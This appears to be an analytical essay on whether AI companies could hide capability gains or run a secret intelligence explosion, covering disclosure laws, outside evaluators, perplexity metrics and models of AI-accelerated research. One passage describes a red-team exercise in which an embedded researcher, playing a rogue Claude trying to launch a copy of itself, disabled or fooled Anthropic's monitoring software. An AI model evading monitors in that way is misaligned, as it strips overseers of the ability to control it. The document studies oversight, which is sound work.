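#### Spies and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a famous example of a large technical secret. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for, because the War Department told only a few of its leaders. Most workers knew little beyond their own jobs. Harry Truman received his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

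Soviet intelligence knew much more than Congress. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. When Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. In 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of nearly the same design.

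Efforts to keep the Allied atomic bomb project secret also helped reveal it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the subject had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

AI companies face similar threats but have much weaker security than an army at war. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public, including voters and regulators who might have wanted to respond, first heard about the theft from The New York Times in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

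The argument for racing in secret depends on keeping rivals from finding out. If a competitor learns of a capability gain through a spy, a recruit or a stolen file, the public's ignorance gives the leader no advantage in the race. A developer could therefore hide a gain from the people who might restrain it but fail to hide it from its rivals.

### What developers do hide

Companies are much more consistent about hiding how they achieved their gains than about hiding the gains themselves. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning text of its model o1 from users partly because rivals could use it to train their own models to reason the same way. Yet all four companies in METR's spring review let METR, an evaluator that doesn't compete with them, read their models' raw reasoning text.

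Rivals can also copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Rivals need access to a model to copy it this way, so withholding the model offers some protection even when everyone knows what it can do.

The companies have also become slower to publish research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The same month, Business Insider reported that DeepMind was stopping some departing staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year. Six months is a long time in a field where the median model has held first place for about seven weeks. But rivals may notice, as Flyorov did, if a group that used to publish often stops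 writing about a particular subject.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek matched the model with R1 a little over four months later. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. The announcement may have helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked, although DeepSeek could already have been pursuing it.

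Anthropic seems to have expected its secrets to last for months after it announced Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations in April 2026. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, predicted at the time that other companies would release similar models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A company that expects such a lead after an announcement has little need to hide the capability, because it can publish the scores and rely on rivals' difficulty in reproducing them.

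### Who has to be told

From late 2023, an order by President Biden required American developers to tell the federal government about the training of very large models, including the results of safety tests, even before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later rules deal mostly with danger and much less with capability.

The table compares these rules with the main voluntary arrangements.

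| Rule or practice | Who learns | What they learn | How soon | Do rivals learn it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | No |
| California's SB 53, incidents | The same office | Certain serious safety failures | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not directly |
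| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That a model will pass a threshold of training computation | Within two weeks of the developer knowing | Possibly, from a public list of models |
| METR's spring 2026 review | METR, then the public | Internal models and private data, then redacted findings | METR during the review, the public nine weeks later | Only what METR publishes |
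| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Much of what employees can see | Potentially within days | Only what the evaluators publish |
| OpenAI's pretraining figures | Everyone | Progress on one measure | When OpenAI chooses | Yes |

#### The laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it covers systems a company uses but hasn't released. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks, which the state keeps confidential. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

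A jump could still go unreported, because the developer writes its own assessments and SB 53 doesn't require it to send test scores to the state. A sudden, large gain in mathematics, or in designing other models, might not appear in a summary if the developer judged that it posed no catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the example of the $100 billion prize, keeping the gain secret would be worth $10 billion if the secret were certain to hold, so a single fine would equal at most one ten-thousandth of the benefit.

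New York modelled much of its RAISE Act on the California law but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer could comply with both laws and still largely conceal a capability from its rivals, because the reports go to officials.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer can know before training ends that a model will cross it. This could give the Commission very early notice of a large model. But the number of operations is a poor guide to how good the model will be, and a jump that came from a better method might not change the number. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market. It largely exempts research before that point, and its recitals exclude some models that companies use only internally. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to give the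 EU's AI Office a full report on the model until around the time they put it on the market.

Governments can learn more through informal contact with AI companies. In June 2026, OpenAI kept the White House informed about a new model's abilities before releasing it. Such briefings can be quicker and more detailed than a legally required report, but the company can decide what to leave out.

#### Outside evaluators

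For years, evaluators mostly looked at a model shortly before its launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 dated the day each model came out. Reports published only at launch provide no warning about a model that never launches. One person Axios interviewed in July 2026 said evaluators' time had also shrunk, from about five weeks to as little as five days in some cases.

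METR's spring review covered whole companies, whether or not they were about to release anything. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, any time before it approved the release of its information. A developer with something to hide could have done so, although METR would have known.

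METR also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for three weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says he had to imagine he was an evil Claude trying to launch a rogue copy of itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says he disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. The exercise tested whether an AI system could hide something from its developer, and it also showed that a company could give an outsider access to its internal systems.

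The autumn review of Anthropic went deeper but gave the company more control over what METR could publish. METR conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics, and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything. METR could respond only by describing its access, disclosing that there were redactions and saying whether its findings depended on them, Zvi explains. The redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, and METR's team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

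Congress could probably get the full version. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, after Axios published its account, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the companies' employees.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September could discover a capability jump sooner than any periodic review. McCandlish said these evaluators were separate from METR's autumn work, according to ETV Bharat. Their value will depend on what they may report and to whom. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shorter deployment lag makes restraint easier. Evaluators would shorten the lag if they could confirm to rivals that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but not if they could report only to the company's managers.

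The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, could add to the number of insiders who might know about a hidden capability gain. According to the Associated Press and other reports, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor would learn of a hidden system only if the audit covered unreleased models. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't punish a company for limiting what its auditor examines, and nothing in those reports suggests that rivals would see the results.

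#### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed more than any of these rules required when Pachocki published a graph of the company's progress in pretraining, including results from its newest models. Companies usually treat such data as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The graph shows log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct token a probability *P*, its error on that token is −ln *P*, and log-perplexity is the average of these errors. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own computer code. Assuming that it used natural logarithms, as is usual, its scores correspond to these typical probabilities:

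| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

New abilities can appear suddenly even when the scores change slowly. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would emerge at which score. Rivals who see the graph can therefore tell how far OpenAI's pretraining has come, but not exactly what a hidden model can do.

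The measure would also completely miss some jumps, such as gains from teaching a finished base model to reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, though it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens.

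Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought shared safety measures mattered more, and proposed that developers agree not to go below certain scores until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI kept its methods secret, so it revealed its progress without telling rivals how to match it. The disclosure may also have benefited the company, since a good score can impress investors and recruits.

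Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which it said was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data and its model divides text the same way.

Anthropic hadn't published an equivalent figure. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may be part of the reason. After its share sale, Anthropic was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, and investors might ask why an important new number hadn't been in its prospectus. Anthropic did tell them in the prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

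## When the new system can itself speed up AI research

An AI system that can do AI research can help its developer build the next system even if no one else ever uses it, whereas a company earns nothing from an ordinary product it keeps off the market. The developer may also have a reason not to sell access, since rivals could use the system in their own research.

When a new system speeds up AI research, the same lead in time also covers more progress. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its new system doubles the pace of its research. By the time its rivals build an equally good system three months later, the leader has done work that would once have taken six months, so the gap in ability is twice as wide as before. The lead in time is still three months, because the rivals now work at the doubled pace too. If each new system speeds up research further, a lead of constant length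 covers more and more progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in ability and power.

In Song and Zhao's model of disclosure, the case for hiding a breakthrough is also stronger when the new system can speed up AI research. In the earlier example, hiding beat full disclosure only if the rival needed more than about five months on average to catch up. If the breakthrough triples the rate at which a firm finishes the second stage, that threshold falls to seven weeks. At that point, though, announcing the system and hiding only the method would be better than either.

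### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in nearly every field. Three works from 2025 explain why a company might go through one in secret. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. The third is an essay called *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*. Together they make roughly this case:

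1. A system that can replace AI researchers is worth more inside the company than on the market.
2. The company that automates research first pulls further ahead, so the winner may take everything.
3. Selling the best system would help rivals catch up.
4. Publicity would provoke rivals, the public and governments.
5. Few people need to know, because AI does most of the work.

AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company. Stix and colleagues imagine a new system taking a company from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from customers might then look small beside the value of using the system internally, especially to a company that cares most about reaching AGI. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably never release its earlier systems.

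The leader pulls further ahead in ability, but its lead in time needn't grow, as the three-month example shows. The lead in time grows only if the leader improves faster than its rivals will when they reach the same point, perhaps because it has bought more chips in the meantime.

Stix and colleagues argue that companies in a winner-take-all market have little reason to give competitors access to their best systems. They also expect companies to share less information about their progress, partly to make the race less intense. Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of an AGI project will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and enemies who might get the project shut down or slowed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds the fear of nationalisation, and of a foreign state stealing the system and quickly catching up.

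The last step matters because using a system widely normally makes it harder to hide. AI workers make this less of a problem because a handful of scientists could direct thousands of them, and the company could monitor everything they wrote and erase their memories afterwards. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether such systems could be trusted.

He guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap. OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4 fits this range, but most of the lags that became known in 2026 were shorter. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

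#### Whether an announcement would make rivals race harder

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because announcing AGI milestones would make rivals speed up. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, and he thinks China's government will find out about the milestones anyway. He therefore wants companies to publish their best internal scores and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the systems they use internally.

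If he is right about rivals, secrecy gives a leader little advantage in the race, though the leader might still hide its progress if it believes secrecy helps. Events in 2026 are some evidence against his view. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work that year, and news of a rival's breakthrough could have persuaded them to stop holding back. Even a company already working at full speed could switch to a better approach once it knew that one existed.

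### Dividing computing power between customers and research

A developer with enough chips can sell a system and use it for research at the same time. An invented example shows how it might divide its computing power:

- The developer has a pool of chips that earns $5 billion a month if all of it serves customers, and proportionally less if only part of it does.
- The developer's ordinary research, which runs on other chips, would finish a decisive successor in 12 months.
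- If the whole pool runs the new system on research, progress is *k* times as fast. If a share *s* of the pool does so, progress is 1 + (*k* − 1) × *s* times as fast.
- The developer wins $100 billion if it finishes the successor before its lead of *L* months runs out, and nothing if it doesn't.

To finish just in time, the developer must give research a share of

*s* = (12/*L* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

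If that comes to more than 100%, the developer can't win and should use the whole pool for customers. The table shows the best share for research in each case.

| Length of lead | Research up to 2 times as fast | Up to 3 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% (too late) | 0% (too late) | 0% (too late) | 56% |
| 3 months | 0% (too late) | 0% (too late) | 75% | 33% |
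| 6 months | 100% | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 9 months | 33% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

A developer with a short lead and a modest research system does best to sell as much as it can. With a slightly longer lead or a slightly better system, winning becomes possible, and the developer should use most of its chips for research. As the lead or the system improves further, research needs a smaller share of the chips, and more can go back to serving customers. With a six-month lead and a system that speeds up research tenfold, the developer can win while using 89% of its chips to serve customers.

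A smaller prize would change some of these choices. In the hardest winnable case, with a six-month lead and a twofold speed-up, the developer gives up $30 billion in sales, which wouldn't be worthwhile for a prize of $20 billion.

The developer also needs to know how long its lead is, which is difficult if rivals hide their progress. Finishing a month sooner costs $5 billion / (*k* − 1) in sales, which is $5 billion with a twofold speed-up and $1.25 billion with a fivefold one. Suppose each month of delay adds three percentage points to the risk that a rival gets there first, which reduces the developer's expected prize by $3 billion. With a fivefold speed-up, the developer should then put the whole pool into research, even if a quarter would probably be enough. With a twofold speed-up, finishing sooner isn't worth the lost sales. So a powerful research system lets a leader keep selling if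 it is confident in its lead, but also reduces the sales it would lose by racing if it is nervous.

Selling the new system might shorten the developer's lead, if rivals use it for research or copy its answers. Suppose selling it would cut a six-month lead to three months. With a threefold speed-up, the developer could no longer win if it sold the new system, so it should withhold it and sell older models. With a tenfold speed-up, it could sell the new system and still win by giving research a third of the pool. Even a developer that needs to withhold the system gains from hiding its existence only if knowing about it would be enough to help rivals.

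### Objections to the argument

#### Paying for the computing power

A company that hides its best system gives up customers and finds it harder to impress investors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon natural gas project, which cost $54 billion. A developer could also raise money by selling weaker models, or by giving limited access to firms in unusually profitable businesses such as quantitative finance.

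Anthropic's share sale shows that investors have the money. But the Channel Tunnel's investors knew what they were funding. A developer hiding a capability gain has to either tell some of its investors, and risk a leak, or ask for tens of billions of dollars without revealing the gain.

Giving up sales can also slow research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better systems bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to improve the next systems. A company that sells only its older models weakens this loop for itself but not for its rivals. The shorter the secret period, the less this matters, because a company can operate for a few months on money it has already raised and chips it has already installed.

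#### Close rivals and gradual progress

A reader of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* objected that competition makes a little extra intelligence less valuable, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The author replied that companies already invest heavily despite strong competition. This reply explains why companies would race, but not why a company seven weeks ahead would expect to win by hiding its gains. In the invented example, a two-month lead is enough only with a tenfold speed-up in research.

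The same reader doubted that progress would come in a sudden jump. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If research speeds up but releases come no more often, each release will be a bigger step than the one before. This is a good explanation of why outsiders might be surprised, but it doesn't show that research will speed up enough to matter.

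A system that speeds up coding might not speed up AI research by as much. One reason is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the constraint.

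Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed for experiments. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

Some improvements also have an upper limit. A program that already runs at half the best possible efficiency can at most double its speed, however capable the AI system improving it. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like these to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. A spurt could still decide a race if the leader needed to stay ahead for only a few months.

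They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that customers pay for. AI systems might become excellent at well-defined, easily checked tasks, such as making training more efficient, without becoming much better at running a business or a laboratory. A developer could then secretly speed up its AI research and still have little to sell.

#### Selling and internal use together

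Anthropic already sells Claude to the public while using AI for its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents carry out research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic also kept Model 2 off the market, although AI/TLDR (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5. Stix and colleagues predicted this kind of internal-only use. But Anthropic told the public about the model, so the case supports their prediction that developers would withhold models from release more than the prediction of secrecy.

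Kokotajlo conceded that secrecy would be difficult if AGI had to learn from millions of interactions with customers, but he didn't expect this to be necessary.

#### Winning over governments and rivals

A leader might benefit from revealing its lead, because in some patent-race models a follower that learns it is behind slows down or quits. Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2018 charter, which might have this effect. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer would have to reveal its progress to invoke this promise. However, OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case, and a company in second place may well doubt that the leader is safe enough to help. Other followers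 might instead try harder, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts.

A developer can ask the government for money, better security and protection from lawsuits while hiding its new system from rivals and the public. Kokotajlo thinks even company leaders with bad intentions would tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who already supported it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A company might still avoid government backing for fear of losing control of its technology.

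### How much AI has sped up AI research

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that Raj reports. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

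Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to do the rating. If those models overrate Claude, the 26% is too high. But a steady bias wouldn't explain such a large rise in six months.

The amount of work AI leads is separate from how much it speeds the work up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because METR compared the company with its own past, so its figure also includes the effects of extra chips and staff.

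Coding has sped up much more than research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure, since longer programs aren't necessarily better. But an eightfold rise in code alongside a less than twofold gain in research is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict if coding were half the job.

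Claude may be getting better at making research decisions. In Anthropic's comparison of such decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also warns that staff find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The absence of fully autonomous research is therefore only mildly reassuring.

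#### OpenAI's figures

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

According to a chart highlighted by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, they used it heavily for about five weeks before OpenAI began releasing it.

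OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. It didn't publish the share, which could still be small. Both figures show OpenAI moving computing power towards internal use, as the argument for secret acceleration predicts. But OpenAI was also selling its models at the time, and it chose to publish the figures.

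#### Whether the process can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better models help researchers find better training methods, which produce better models. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

- How much research effort improves training methods. Effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% increase in effort seems to bring about a 1% increase in efficiency.
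- How much better methods improve models. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
- How much a better model adds to research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first quantity is about 1 and the second is about 6.5, so each extra ECI point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

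They estimated the actual figure by comparing early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, with spring 2026, when Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models gained about 16 ECI points over roughly that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Even 9% is probably an overestimate, because staff tend to exaggerate and their labour is only one input to research.

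The margin may be shrinking. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff guessed that the company's best internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. If the two models were three months apart, or about 6.5 points at the recent pace, productivity would have risen by about 11% per point. If they were two months apart, it would have risen by 17% per point, above the threshold. These are only guesses, and Anthropic's index isn't identical to the ECI, so we can't tell from these figures whether the loop has become strong enough.

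A leader can benefit from accelerating in secret even without a self-sustaining loop, if its system helps it more than rivals' systems help them for long enough to reach the prize. If each point adds 9% to research effort, a typical seven-week lead gives a developer about 18% more research effort than its nearest rival. A jump of 5.8 points, the size Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview against its own trend, gives a developer about 65% more research effort than it had before.

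In the invented example, the developer would still need a lead of more than seven months to finish its successor in time, even if that extra effort turned fully into speed and it left no computing power for customers. If each point raised research effort by 15%, the same jump would more than double that effort, and a lead of a little over five months would be enough.
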